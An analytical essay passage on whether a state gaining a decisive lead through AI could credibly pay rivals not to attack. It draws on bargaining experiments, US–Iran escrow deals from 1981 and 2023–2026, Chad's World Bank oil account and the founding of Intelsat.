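Each student played 11 opponents and then went through all of them again. On the first pass, rivals rejected 54% of first offers in the long game and 55% in the short one. On the second pass, they rejected 63% and 51%. A gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if the length of the game had no effect. The evidence of an effect is stronger for generous offers. Rivals rejected 61% of offers of 70 cents or more in the long game and 35% in the short one. Leaders in the short game also offered too little, an average of 56 cents on the first pass and 63 cents on the second, which helps to explain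 why so many rivals fought when they should have settled.

Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, had also found in 2009 that a longer future led to more wasteful outcomes. The Nanjing students fought less when the same two people played together for 20 rounds, which seems to contradict this. But in their game, the rival recovered its early strength at the start of every round and could punish a leader who had paid too little in the last one. In Tingley's game, a longer future only gives the leader more time in the stronger position. A leader that rises once, through AI, and stays ahead is much closer to Tingley's case. Repetition also had a drawback in Nanjing, where a rival that had fought in one round was 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next.

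Experience brought players closer to what the theory predicts, whether that was war or peace. In Nanjing, it nearly eliminated fighting when fighting was expensive, while in Tingley's long game it made rivals more likely to fight. Tingley also ran the long game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture offered more in the first period and rejected offers 9 percentage points more often, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. If officials understand their situation better than students do, they may be harder to buy off when power is about to shift sharply.

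### What the games leave untested

The stakes were small. Students in the American side-payment experiment took home an average of $22, including a $20 fee for taking part, and students in Nanjing earned about $10. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives. Larger stakes might make rivals more careful, as the higher cost of fighting did in Nanjing, but they might also make a rival less willing to trust a leader's word. It is therefore hard to say which way the small stakes bias the results.

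Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, but suggests repeating the experiment with military officers. Tingley also cites research finding more support for preventive war among conservatives, who were scarce in the student sample. Every player in these games decided alone, whereas a government needs the agreement of ministers, generals and legislators, some of whom may gain from a fight or a payment.

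The games were also short, and the players knew exactly when the odds would change and by how much, whereas rivals of an AI leader know neither. The experiments therefore did not test Krainin and colleagues' argument that unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous. They also did not test borrowing, since no leader could raise more than the current pie, and the rival could not use a payment to arm itself. Abbink and colleagues propose a version in which a larger share now brings more military strength later. They expect generous payments to calm the rival and small ones to alarm it, with more war overall than in their own game.

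None of the games with a shift in power let the leader start a fight or take back what it had paid. A rival that accepted 10 tokens in Nanjing kept them unless it chose to fight. Where the leader's second offer was binding, the computer paid it, and the leader could not pressure the computer as it might pressure a real custodian.

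## Escrow between the United States and Iran, 1981 and 2023

Unlike the computer in the Nanjing experiment, real custodians are banks and governments, which other governments can threaten or reward. The United States and Iran have twice placed money they were bargaining over with a third country. In January 1981, an escrow run by Algeria ended a hostage crisis that had lasted more than 14 months. In September 2023, about $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. In December 2026, Iran was still demanding the release of its frozen assets.

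Both times the money already belonged to Iran, so the United States gave up much less than an AI leader would by paying its rivals out of its own wealth. The United States was also far stronger than Iran throughout, and no sudden shift in power was approaching. But Iran worried, as an AI leader's rivals would, that the stronger side would not pay once the weaker side had given up its means of pressure.

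### Why neither side would move first

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Ten days later President Carter froze Iranian assets under American control, and American companies with claims against Iran obtained court orders tying up many of the same assets. Whichever side acted first, by freeing the hostages or releasing the money, risked getting nothing in return.

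American banks were another obstacle. They had lent money to Iran and did not want to surrender its deposits until the loans were repaid. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Holtzmann, Aldrich, and Brower* (1986) quotes Warren Christopher, the chief American negotiator, on how this was resolved. Iran wanted all its overseas deposits back, so the banks gave them up briefly, and the escrow agent immediately sent most of the money back to the banks to pay off the loans.

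### The exchange of January 1981

Algeria carried messages between the two governments and announced the settlement, known as the Algiers Accords. The main text is the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), or General Declaration. Each state formally notified Algeria of its consent, and Algeria then declared that the two had made "interdependent commitments".

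Under the General Declaration, the United States first had to move the Iranian assets to a central bank acceptable to both sides, which would hold them in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the Algerian government certified to its central bank that the 52 remaining hostages had left Iran safely, that bank would order the release of the money.

Until then, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left within the 72 hours, the money would still go to Iran and its creditors. If they did not leave in time, or if Iran withdrew, the money would go back to the United States. The notice period gave Iran time to fly the hostages out before an American cancellation took effect, so once the money was in escrow, Iran could safely release them before being paid.

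The two sides chose the Bank of England to hold the assets. The United States transferred gold, securities and cash there on 20 January 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 63-A15 (I:G)-FT* (1986). After Algeria certified that the hostages had left, the Bank of England began paying out on Algeria's instructions. Ronald Reagan was inaugurated the same day, according to the Embassy of Algeria in Washington's *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*. With the assets already in escrow, Iran did not have to trust a new president to pay for the hostages it had just freed.

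The United States moved about $7.96 billion in January 1981 and another $2.04 billion in August, the second sum from Iranian deposits at banks in the country. The table shows how the money was divided.

| Destination | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to repay loans made by groups of banks | $3.67 billion |
| Bank of England, to cover other bank debts and disputed sums | $1.42 billion |
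| Iran, in January 1981 | about $2.87 billion |
| Security Account for claims against Iran, in August 1981 | $1.00 billion |
| Iran, in August 1981 | about $1.04 billion |

Iran therefore received about 39% of the money directly. The rest paid its debts or stood behind claims against it.

The United States kept its promise with the August transfer, even though the hostages had already gone home. The transfer was late because the banking arrangements took almost seven months instead of the planned 30 days. A stronger state may therefore keep its word after the other side has lost its leverage. But the United States also had its own reasons to complete the transfer, because American claimants stood to gain from the Security Account.

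### Money in the payer's own bank

The $3.67 billion for the loans moved from the neutral custodian to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held it under its "sole direction". The sum proved too large, partly because Iran had already repaid some of the lenders. With interest, the surplus had reached $399 million by the end of 1983 and $485 million by March 1986.

The accords did not specify what should happen to a surplus in this account. The Americans had drafted a clause sending any surplus to the Bank of England, but Iran, for unrelated reasons, rejected the document that contained it. The US Treasury nevertheless told the Federal Reserve on 20 January to follow the clause, then reversed the instruction ten days later. Iran filed a claim for the money in 1982. The United States acknowledged Iran's interest in it but argued that the two governments would have to negotiate a new agreement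 before it had to pay.

In August 1986 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found that nobody could have intended the Federal Reserve to keep the surplus forever, and that the United States would not meet its obligations until it returned the money. Holtzmann and the tribunal's two other American judges dissented, arguing that the American promise to restore Iran's financial position required only lifting the freeze and did not apply to money that Iran had since set aside for its debts.

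For more than five years, the gap in the text favoured the side that held the money. The accords did require that Iran receive whatever was left of the $1.42 billion at the Bank of England once all disputes were over, but that also took a long time. A settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) included an agreement to move the remaining balance into the Security Account.

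### A fund for future claims

The accords ended the lawsuits against Iran in American courts and sent unsettled claims to binding arbitration before a new tribunal in The Hague. American claimants gave up their hold on Iranian property, and the Security Account was meant to assure them that Iran would still pay if they won. Iran had to keep at least $500 million in the account until the tribunal's president certified that every award against Iran had been paid, and would then receive whatever was left.

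A Dutch bank, N.V. Settlement Bank, held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The treaty, published on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, granted the Dutch banks immunity from lawsuits over this work. Algeria requested protection for its central bank too, in a note published in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad (1981). Iran and the United States waived their immunity in disputes about the account and accepted the authority of the Amsterdam courts and the tribunal.

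Iran refilled the account for years, and a 1982 ruling let it use the interest to do so. On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. The Dutch bank notified Iran, which stopped refilling the account. The balance was still below $500 million when the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled on the matter in *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

Iran argued that the account had paid every award in full and at once, and that only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest. The United States replied that the accords set a fixed minimum balance, whatever the size of the claims, and that the deposit also gave Iran a reason to keep cooperating with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. It added that the pending claims exceeded $500 million if its own counterclaim against Iran was included. The tribunal found Iran in non-compliance,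 as it recalled in a later case about Iran's duty to maintain the minimum balance.

The account opened with $1 billion, so by November 1992 it had paid out at least $746 million, plus whatever Iran had added. The money already in the account continued to pay claims after Iran stopped cooperating. But Iran had only promised to add more, and it stopped doing so once the remaining claims looked small. A rival offered an escrow account with a first deposit and a promise of later ones should therefore count only on the first deposit.

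Iran complained that the United States had posted no security for awards to Iran, and that no other state had ever had to provide a guarantee like Iran's in international litigation. Iran could try to enforce its awards in the courts of any country, but no fund had been set aside to pay them. The American Society of International Law reports one award that required the United States to pay Iran about $29.1 million and return several properties. Another Iranian claim involved a trust account for American arms sales to Iran. The two governments settled all or part of it only in 2016, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

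### Six billion dollars in Qatar

By 2023, American sanctions had trapped billions of dollars of Iranian oil revenue in South Korean banks. Qatar then brokered a deal in which Iran released five detained Americans and about $6 billion moved to Doha (The National, *The $24bn question*, 2026). The money went into special accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank (Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, *قصة أموال إيران المجمدة في قطر*). Both sides accepted Qatar because it had been a reliable mediator and had a stable banking system. South Korea was glad to be rid of a source of political pressure.

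Majed Al Ansari, the spokesman of Qatar's foreign ministry, said the 2023 agreement let Iran spend the money only on humanitarian goods such as food, medicine and medical equipment, under strict international supervision (Kurdistan24, *قطر*, 2026).

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, a few weeks after the transfer. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, the United States refroze the money "de facto" as regional tensions rose and wider talks between Washington and Tehran stalled, and the accounts were still closed in July 2026. Iran had freed the five Americans before the refreeze, and its government complains that it has been denied full access to the money.

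The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the money became part of the negotiations to end the war. In May, Iran asked for $24 billion, half when a deal was signed and half within 60 days. The National notes that Iran did not explain the figure, which may have included funds in other countries. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that, according to Iran's chief negotiator, provided for two releases of $6 billion each.

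Iran's president announced on 29 June that Qatar would release the first $6 billion, but American officials said that Iran had not yet received any frozen assets, according to Business Standard's *Qatar to release $6 bn in frozen assets amid US talks* (2026). Al Ansari confirmed the next day that Qatar had transferred nothing. A diplomat familiar with the mediation told reporters that the two sides disagreed about who would control the spending. Washington wanted Iran to list the goods it would buy and get American approval, which Tehran regarded as interference in its affairs.

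The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and fighting resumed in July. Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze active iraniene* reports that around the beginning of November, Qatar proposed unblocking more than $6 billion as part of a deal to reopen the strait. The United States would lift its sanctions first, and Iran would then reopen the strait. To reduce the risk to the United States of going first, Iran agreed to shorten the interval from seven days to two.

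The plan had not led to an agreement by early December. Yeni Şafak's *Qatari PM's talks with Trump, Vance yield 'good progress' on Iran* reports that an Iranian official had denied that the two sides were discussing an exchange of $8 billion for the reopening of the strait. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that President Trump said on 1 December, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," while Iran still listed the release of its frozen assets among seven conditions for reopening the strait. Qatar was still trying to revive the talks.

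### What makes a custodian independent

Algeria only had to confirm that 52 people had left Iran, and the money then moved without further consent from either government. Qatar's officials, by contrast, say they carry out whatever Washington and Tehran agree on and cannot decide alone. If a custodian needs both sides' consent to pay, either side can block the payment, and a side that already has what it wanted loses little by doing so. The United States refroze the money after getting its five citizens back.

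Restrictions on how a recipient can spend money create more opportunities to block it. In 1981, a single certificate released the money that Iran received directly, and Iran could spend it as it chose. The money held in Qatar in 2023 was available only for particular goods, so someone had to approve its use. A government may need such restrictions to defend the payment at home, but they make the payment worth less to the recipient and give the payer a way to stop it later.

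The accords also divided the work among several institutions. The Bank of England held the money, Algeria's central bank gave the orders, and the Algerian government certified the facts. The tribunal, which decided what the agreements required, ruled against the United States over the surplus and against Iran over the Security Account. These rulings suggest it was independent of both governments, but it could not itself put the missing money into the account.

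A custodian may also be unable to pay because the leader has put pressure on the banks it would have to use. The National reports that the United States has had Iranian funds frozen in Japan, South Korea, Luxembourg and Iraq, and that sanctions make it difficult for China to transfer Iranian oil revenue thought to be worth more than $20 billion. China is not an American ally, so the recipient needs more than a custodian outside the leader's alliances. It also has to be able to spend the money without using banks that the leader can punish.

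In the first numbered paragraph of the Algiers Accords, the United States pledged not to intervene politically or militarily in Iran's internal affairs. The pledge had no money behind it, so Iran had no deposit to collect when the United States attacked in 2026, whether or not the attack legally breached the pledge.

An AI leader's deal with a rival would be harder to put in escrow than the release of the hostages. The hostages left on a particular day, but a rival would have to keep its promise not to attack or sabotage the leader for as long as an attack was possible. A custodian would therefore face the same timing problem as a leader paying directly, because by the time it was safe to pay, the leader could stop the payment. The right to withdraw on 72 hours' notice would defeat the purpose, since the leader could wait until its power had grown, cancel the deal and get its deposit back.

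Some parts of a deal could follow the 1981 pattern. If the rival agreed to dismantle a particular weapon or admit inspectors, a neutral state could certify that the rival had done so, and the custodian could pay the same day. The leader would get something it could verify, and the rival would be paid before the balance of power changed. These exchanges could be small and frequent, like the instalments that Schwarz and Sonin recommend. But they would not pay the rival for its continued restraint, and some of what it gave up might be the leverage that made the leader pay.

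For the remainder, the rival has to judge how likely the custodian is to pay after the leader has grown stronger. In the earlier example, the rival needed 2.65 beyond its later share to make peace worthwhile. If it thinks the custodian has an 80% chance of paying, the leader has to deposit about 3.31. At 50%, the deposit rises to 5.30, more than half of everything the two sides have to divide. The Qatari case gives the rival reason to doubt that the chance is high, because the United States blocked the money without using force against the custodian. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could press any custodian harder than the United States pressed Qatar, and if the rival expects the custodian to give in, no deposit is large enough.

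## Chad's oil revenue account, 1999 to 2008

When Iran freed the hostages in 1981, its money was already at the Bank of England. But an AI leader that pledged a share of its future profits would be promising money it had yet to earn, and would have to keep making deposits after it had grown stronger. Chad made a similar promise in 1999, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world and expected to start exporting oil within a few years. It agreed that its oil income would go into a London account that the World Bank could freeze, and that it would spend most of the money on reducing poverty. Just over two years after the first exports, Chad's parliament rewrote the terms.

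### Why the World Bank wanted control over the money

Chad is landlocked, so foreign companies could sell its oil only by building a pipeline of about 1,070 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. The project would cost an estimated $3.7 billion, most of which the companies and their banks had to spend before they earned anything. Once they had spent it, the government could seize the wells or raise taxes, and the companies could not move what they had built. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) reports that Exxon, the lead company, refused to go ahead without the World Bank.

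The World Bank, a lender owned by its member governments, provided only about 9% of the project's estimated cost, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). The companies mainly wanted the protection the Bank offered. *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains the theory that a government will hesitate to break its contracts with investors if it could lose future loans from such lenders as a result.

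The Bank was also worried, because in many poor countries oil money had enriched a small elite and helped to pay for corruption and repression. At a 1998 workshop on countries that depend on oil and minerals, the Bank found only a handful, including Botswana and Chile, that had spent most of the income productively. That July, 86 campaign groups asked the Bank to suspend its part in the project and described massacres of civilians by Chad's security forces. The Bank agreed to take part on the condition that Chad commit by law to spending the oil money on development.

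### The 1999 revenue law

In January 1999, Chad's parliament passed the Petroleum Revenue Management Law. The oil companies were to pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account at Citibank in London. The account first covered Chad's repayments to the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, and the rest went to Chad in fixed shares. The table shows how the government had to divide each $100 of royalties left after debt payments, and what later happened to each share.

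| Purpose | Share of $100 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Fund, savings for when the oil runs out | $10.00 | Chad abolished the fund in December 2005 |
| Oil-producing region in the south | $4.50 | Chad kept up the payments |
| "Priority sectors" such as health, education and roads | $72.00 | A promise about the whole budget replaced this share in 2006 |
| General budget | $13.50 | The government could spend it freely |

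The law did not cover taxes on the oil companies, which nobody expected to bring in money until 2014.

A committee known as the Collège reviewed the spending plans. Five of its nine members came from the state, including a supreme court judge and the head of the central bank, and four represented campaign groups, unions, human rights organisations and religious bodies. The committee could reject a plan but could not enforce its decisions. The account was in London, but a Chadian law set the rules for dividing the money, and Chad's parliament could amend it.

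### How the arrangement broke down

The first dispute came in August 2000, before any oil had flowed. The companies had paid Chad a $25 million signing bonus, and President Idriss Déby's government spent part of it on weapons. Gould and Winters put the share at one-fifth, while the World Bank's evaluators describe it as large. The law did not cover the bonus, but the Bank thought the purchase violated the spirit of the agreement.

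Exports began in October 2003, over a year ahead of schedule. The planners had assumed an oil price of $15.25 a barrel, but the price averaged $65 between 2004 and 2007. From 2003 to 2008, Chad earned almost $4.4 billion from oil, 17 times the projected amount.

Déby meanwhile gained influence over the Collège. His supporters controlled parliament, which chose two of the Collège's members. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, and in 2004 he chose a new head of the supreme court, an appointment that Gould and Winters say violated the constitution. The Collège still published a report that year criticizing overpriced goods and contracts awarded without competitive bidding, but the government did not have to act on it.

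In early 2005, Chad asked the World Bank to let it spend more of the oil money as it chose. The Bank urged it to give the rules time to work. On 29 December, parliament abolished the Future Generations Fund, released its $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors. On 6 January 2006, the Bank suspended about $124 million in aid payments, as Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reports, and blocked the government's withdrawals from the London account.

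The freeze kept the government from the money already in London, but the oil was still under its jurisdiction. At the government's request, the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time, and the two public lenders agreed to waive the requirement that they do so. The evaluators mention unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise the companies' operations. One person they interviewed described the account as a flimsy safeguard.

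In April 2006, rebels attacked the capital. Later that month, the oil minister threatened to stop the flow of oil unless the Bank ended the freeze or the companies paid $125 million directly to the treasury. The Bank backed down three days before the deadline, according to the journalist Mekay (2006). Gould and Winters attribute the Bank's retreat to pressure from France and the United States. American companies owned 65% of the oil project, and Washington valued Chad as an ally against terrorism.

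Chad and the World Bank signed a new agreement on 14 July 2006, according to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*. The Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund and dropped the rules for dividing oil income. In return, Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors. This looked more ambitious than the original rule, which had applied only to royalties and dividends, but the Bank had just shown that it would give way under pressure. The evaluators could find no basis for the 70% figure.

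That same year, Déby demanded more money from the oil companies. Chevron and Petronas, Exxon's two partners, agreed to higher taxes that brought in another $450 million. Gould and Winters write that both companies knew Chinese firms were ready to replace them.

In 2007, Chad spent about 58% of its own budget on priority sectors, mainly because military spending had risen sharply. The World Bank asked informally in March 2008 whether Chad would repay its loans early, and requested this directly in August. Chad repaid $65.7 million on 5 September, less than two weeks of its oil revenue that year. In a statement included in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the Bank explained that Chad had again failed to devote enough money to reducing poverty.

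Chad's government maintains that the Bank withdrew unilaterally. Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, says the Bank's alternative to accepting repayment was a long and uncertain dispute. Repayment ended the Bank's control over the account. The European Union, which had also lent money, later accepted repayment too, after Chad began arbitration against it.

### The obsolescing bargain

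The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company opens a mine, the host government needs its money and skills and has to offer good terms. Once the company has paid for the mine, it cannot take its money back out. The government can then raise taxes or demand a share of the business, and the company will stay as long as the mine earns more than it costs to run. The original terms become obsolete because the company has lost the bargaining position they were based on.

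Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, apply the idea to the World Bank as well as the oil companies. The Bank's strongest threat in 1999 was to withhold its approval, without which Exxon would not build. Once construction began, the Bank could no longer use that threat. It could still withhold aid, but aid mattered less to Chad as oil income grew. The $124 million that the Bank suspended in 2006 equalled about 41% of Chad's oil revenue in 2005, but would have equalled only 10% in 2007 and less than 7% in 2008.

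Chad's growing strength also made the companies unreliable partners for the Bank. They had wanted the Bank involved to discourage the government from breaking its word. But once they had built the pipeline, a halt in exports would have cost them a great deal, so paying Chad directly was cheaper than defending an account meant for its poor.

### What the account achieved

The lenders got their money back. The share of Chad's own spending that went to priority sectors rose from 49% in 2004 to 58% in 2007, and about $1 billion went to health, education and rural development over those years. Paved roads grew from 300 to 1,200 kilometres, and the share of people with access to clean water rose from 34% to 48%. The oil-producing region also received its share of the revenue. Gould and Winters say Déby cut that share in 2006, but the evaluators' records show payments continuing through 2008, with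 nearly 80% of the roughly $110 million set aside already spent.

Much of the other spending achieved little. The evaluators expected 14 new hospitals and 85 new health centres to stand unused for years, mostly for lack of staff, equipment and medicine. Child mortality did not fall, and Chad's governance worsened on every World Bank indicator between 2000 and 2007. Military spending rose from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009, according to Crisis Group figures cited by Gould and Winters.

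Whether Chad was better off for the Bank's involvement depends on what would have happened without it. The evaluators argue that rising oil prices would have led companies to build the pipeline anyway, perhaps a year or two later, and that Chad would probably have spent less on development. Gould and Winters conclude that the Bank arguably did irreparable harm, because it helped an authoritarian government get the money to arm itself. Exxon's refusal to proceed alone supports their view as of 2000, but Exxon would probably have changed its mind once oil reached $65 a barrel.

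### Did circumstances excuse the breach?

Chad's government blames the failure on war. Rebellion broke out in the Darfur region of neighbouring Sudan in 2003, refugees crossed into Chad, and rebels based in Sudan attacked the capital in April 2006 and February 2008. The government says it had to pay for defence and rebuilding, and that the Bank's rules were too restrictive. The evaluators agree that the rules were too rigid and that spending shares were reasonably close to the agreed levels in the first years.

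The dates weaken this defence. Parliament changed the law more than three months before the first attack on the capital, although parts of the army had already rebelled in 2004 and 2005. The government had also spent part of its signing bonus on weapons years before the Darfur rebellion. Gould and Winters write that Déby helped cause the conflict with Sudan by letting rebels from Darfur operate from Chad. In a 2009 report, Crisis Group argues that oil money allowed him to refuse talks with his opponents and arm his forces beyond what the threat from Sudan required.

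High oil prices are a poor excuse for breaking the deal, because they would have given the government more money to spend freely even if it had kept its promise. Its unrestricted share was 13.5%, or about $34 million of the $250 million that planners expected between 2005 and 2008. Of the $4.4 billion that Chad actually earned from 2003 to 2008, that share would have been nearly $600 million, and more if some of the income was tax that the law did not cover. But $600 million over six years would not have paid for an army on the scale that Déby wanted. Higher prices also gave the government more to gain by breaking the deal, because the restrictions it could escape applied to 86 cents of every extra dollar.

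An escrow agreement could let the payer keep more money in an emergency. But someone other than the payer must decide when there is an emergency, since the payer can nearly always point to a threat. An AI leader could cite its rivals' military programmes, as Déby cited Sudan.

### How far the case applies to an AI leader

Chad was much weaker than its lenders throughout, whereas an AI leader would become stronger than the states it had promised to pay, which makes the case more discouraging for a rival. The World Bank could cut off its aid to Chad and block a bank account that Chad could not seize, and governments friendly to the Bank supplied much of Chad's other aid. The Bank still gave up much of the agreement within four months. Its member governments wanted Chad's oil and its help against terrorism more than they wanted to enforce a spending rule. An AI leader would have more to offer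 third countries, and could probably persuade more of them to ignore a broken promise.

In other respects, Chad's promise was easier to break than an AI leader's would be. The money was meant for Chad's own citizens, and the Bank had little reason to fight for it once Chad had repaid the loans. A rival state would be defending its own income and might still be able to do the leader serious harm.

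Chad's treatment of different groups suggests that a recipient's ability to cause trouble matters. The government abolished the fund for future generations, who could not object, but kept paying the oil-producing south, where rebels had fought in the 1990s partly to keep oil income in the region. This is weak evidence, because the south's share was small and the government reportedly disliked the future generations fund from the start. Still, a rival might expect payment only for as long as it could cause trouble, and if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, the rival would be as unable to object as the future generations were.

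Once the oil companies had built the pipeline, they could not withdraw their investment, just as a rival that lets the AI leader grow stronger cannot get back its chance to attack.

Like Iran's Security Account, the London account could protect only the money that had reached it. An AI leader would control the companies that earned the profits and could order them to stop making deposits, much as Chad got the oil companies to do. It could also rewrite the promise, as Chad's parliament did and as OpenAI did when it abandoned the cap on its investors' profits. In the earlier example, claims on at least 1.83 of the leader's later income had to be beyond its reach. An escrow account funded by the leader's yearly deposits would not meet that condition, however safe the custodian, so the leader would have to hand over assets worth that much before its power grew.

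## Intelsat: a technological leader sells other states a share

Chad kept control of its oil and promised only to spend the income in a certain way. A leader can go further and make other states part-owners of the asset that will earn the income. The United States did this in 1964, when it was far ahead in communications satellites. It founded Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a worldwide satellite network. Member states paid for their shares and received votes, satellite service and a return on their money. The United States held a majority at first, but it agreed to renegotiate and lost the majority under the permanent terms that took effect in 1973.

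### A lead the United States could have kept

The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, prepared for talks with European governments in February 1964, describes the United States as the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. AT&T, which carried almost all overseas calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology.

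The fullest account of why Washington shared its lead is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. The United States was losing the space race and wanted a quick success. It also wanted to win over developing countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. Washington committed itself to a joint system before consulting any foreign government, and none had put much pressure on it. It shared its lead to gain prestige and goodwill, whereas an AI leader would compensate its rivals to avoid an attack.

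A 1962 law created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build the system together with other countries. Telecommunications companies held half its shares and the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares, as much as the founding treaty estimated the whole system would cost, so the United States did not need its partners' money.

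Washington left the United Nations and the developing countries, which it expected to demand one vote per country, out of the negotiations. Twenty-two European governments had formed a common negotiating group, according to the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. When the Americans proposed separate talks, the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", as a note to Chayes's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* records. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after the American law.

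### What the partners bought

Under the agreement, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat held 61% on behalf of the United States, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. Fourteen smaller holders shared the rest. At the estimated total cost of $200 million, the partners' combined 39% would cost them $78 million. Quotas reflected expected international telephone traffic, but the formula also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure.

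Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone. On 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges to users and the larger contracts, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so Comsat had to persuade at least one European member. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement on some of these matters fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. The partners could never overrule Comsat, although the members made most decisions unanimously. Later members could take up to 17% in total, which would shrink every existing member's quota in proportion, so Comsat's could not fall below about 50.6%.

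Comsat also managed the system. It drew up the budgets, chose the contractors and operated the satellites, subject to a committee of members that had to approve any contract above $500,000. When bids were equal in quality, price and delivery time, Comsat and the committee had to spread the work among the members' industries roughly in line with their quotas. Members could use the resulting inventions in the shared system without paying royalties. The treaty excluded rocket technology from this arrangement, and the United States kept it to itself because the rockets that launched satellites could also carry nuclear warheads.

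Users paid charges that covered running costs, repaid the members' capital and gave them a return on it. The permanent terms later set this return close to world interest rates, with an allowance for risk. Owning part of Intelsat was therefore more like making a loan than holding shares in a company that might become hugely profitable. The partners gained more from the service, the technology and their votes than from the dividends.

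Selling a stake appeals to a leader that is short of cash, because the leader receives money instead of paying it. The buyer is compensated only to the extent that the stake turns out to be worth more than its price. The buyer's votes protect this gain, because without them the majority could raise charges, give every contract to its own companies or cut the return.

### From 61% to no more than 40%

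The interim agreement required the members' committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The permanent terms had to protect the members' investments, give every member a say in general policy and admit any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies.

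The treaty set a target of 1 January 1970 for the permanent terms to take effect, but the interim terms would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed. The first head of the American delegation thought one conference would be enough, but the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled in an interview for COMSAT's history project that the negotiations took 27 months. The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

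Under Intelsat's permanent agreements (1971), a member's investment share depended on how much it used the satellites, and Intelsat recalculated it every year. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, including those of at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. Under the second rule, the United States could be outvoted even with two other members on its side. Comsat kept a management contract for six more years, and then Intelsat's own staff took over.

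### Why the United States kept its word

The United States could have stalled and kept its majority, but it did not, partly because everyone involved expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought writes that the Europeans expected to be in a stronger bargaining position by the second negotiation. The American negotiators expected to have to give up influence later in exchange for control now, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

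Powell's commitment problem arises when the side making a promise is growing stronger. With Intelsat the reverse was true, and the Europeans could believe the promise to renegotiate because they would have more power to insist on it when the time came. The same promise from an AI leader with a growing advantage would be much less credible, and Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to offer such a trade if its dominance is increasing.

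The members' investments were a weaker safeguard. Once Comsat had spent the money on satellites, the partners could not withdraw it at will, any more than the oil companies could recover their pipeline from Chad. But the treaties limited what a member could lose. User charges returned some of its capital each year, and a member that did not join the permanent organisation could have its stake bought out at book value, meaning original cost less depreciation and debts. If the two sides disagreed about the amount, Intelsat had to set aside the sum it had offered. However, the United States could easily afford the sums these rules covered, so following the rules cost it little.

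The ground stations probably did more. A satellite call between New York and Paris needs a station at each end, and only France could allow one on French soil. The United States also needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, and each country had one vote on that decision. It could launch satellites without its partners, but it could not run an international telephone service without them, and this was as true in 1973 as in 1964. The partners could withdraw their cooperation at any time, an option that an AI leader's rivals would lose.

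We cannot separate these causes from one case, especially since breaking a promise would also have lost the United States the goodwill it had founded Intelsat to win. That motive weakened when the Cold War ended. Other satellites and undersea cables had also taken business from Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### The rival that stayed out

American officials described their plans to Soviet counterparts at a meeting in Switzerland in 1964. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, they ended by explaining why the United States, as the pioneer, would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet side listened attentively but asked few questions.

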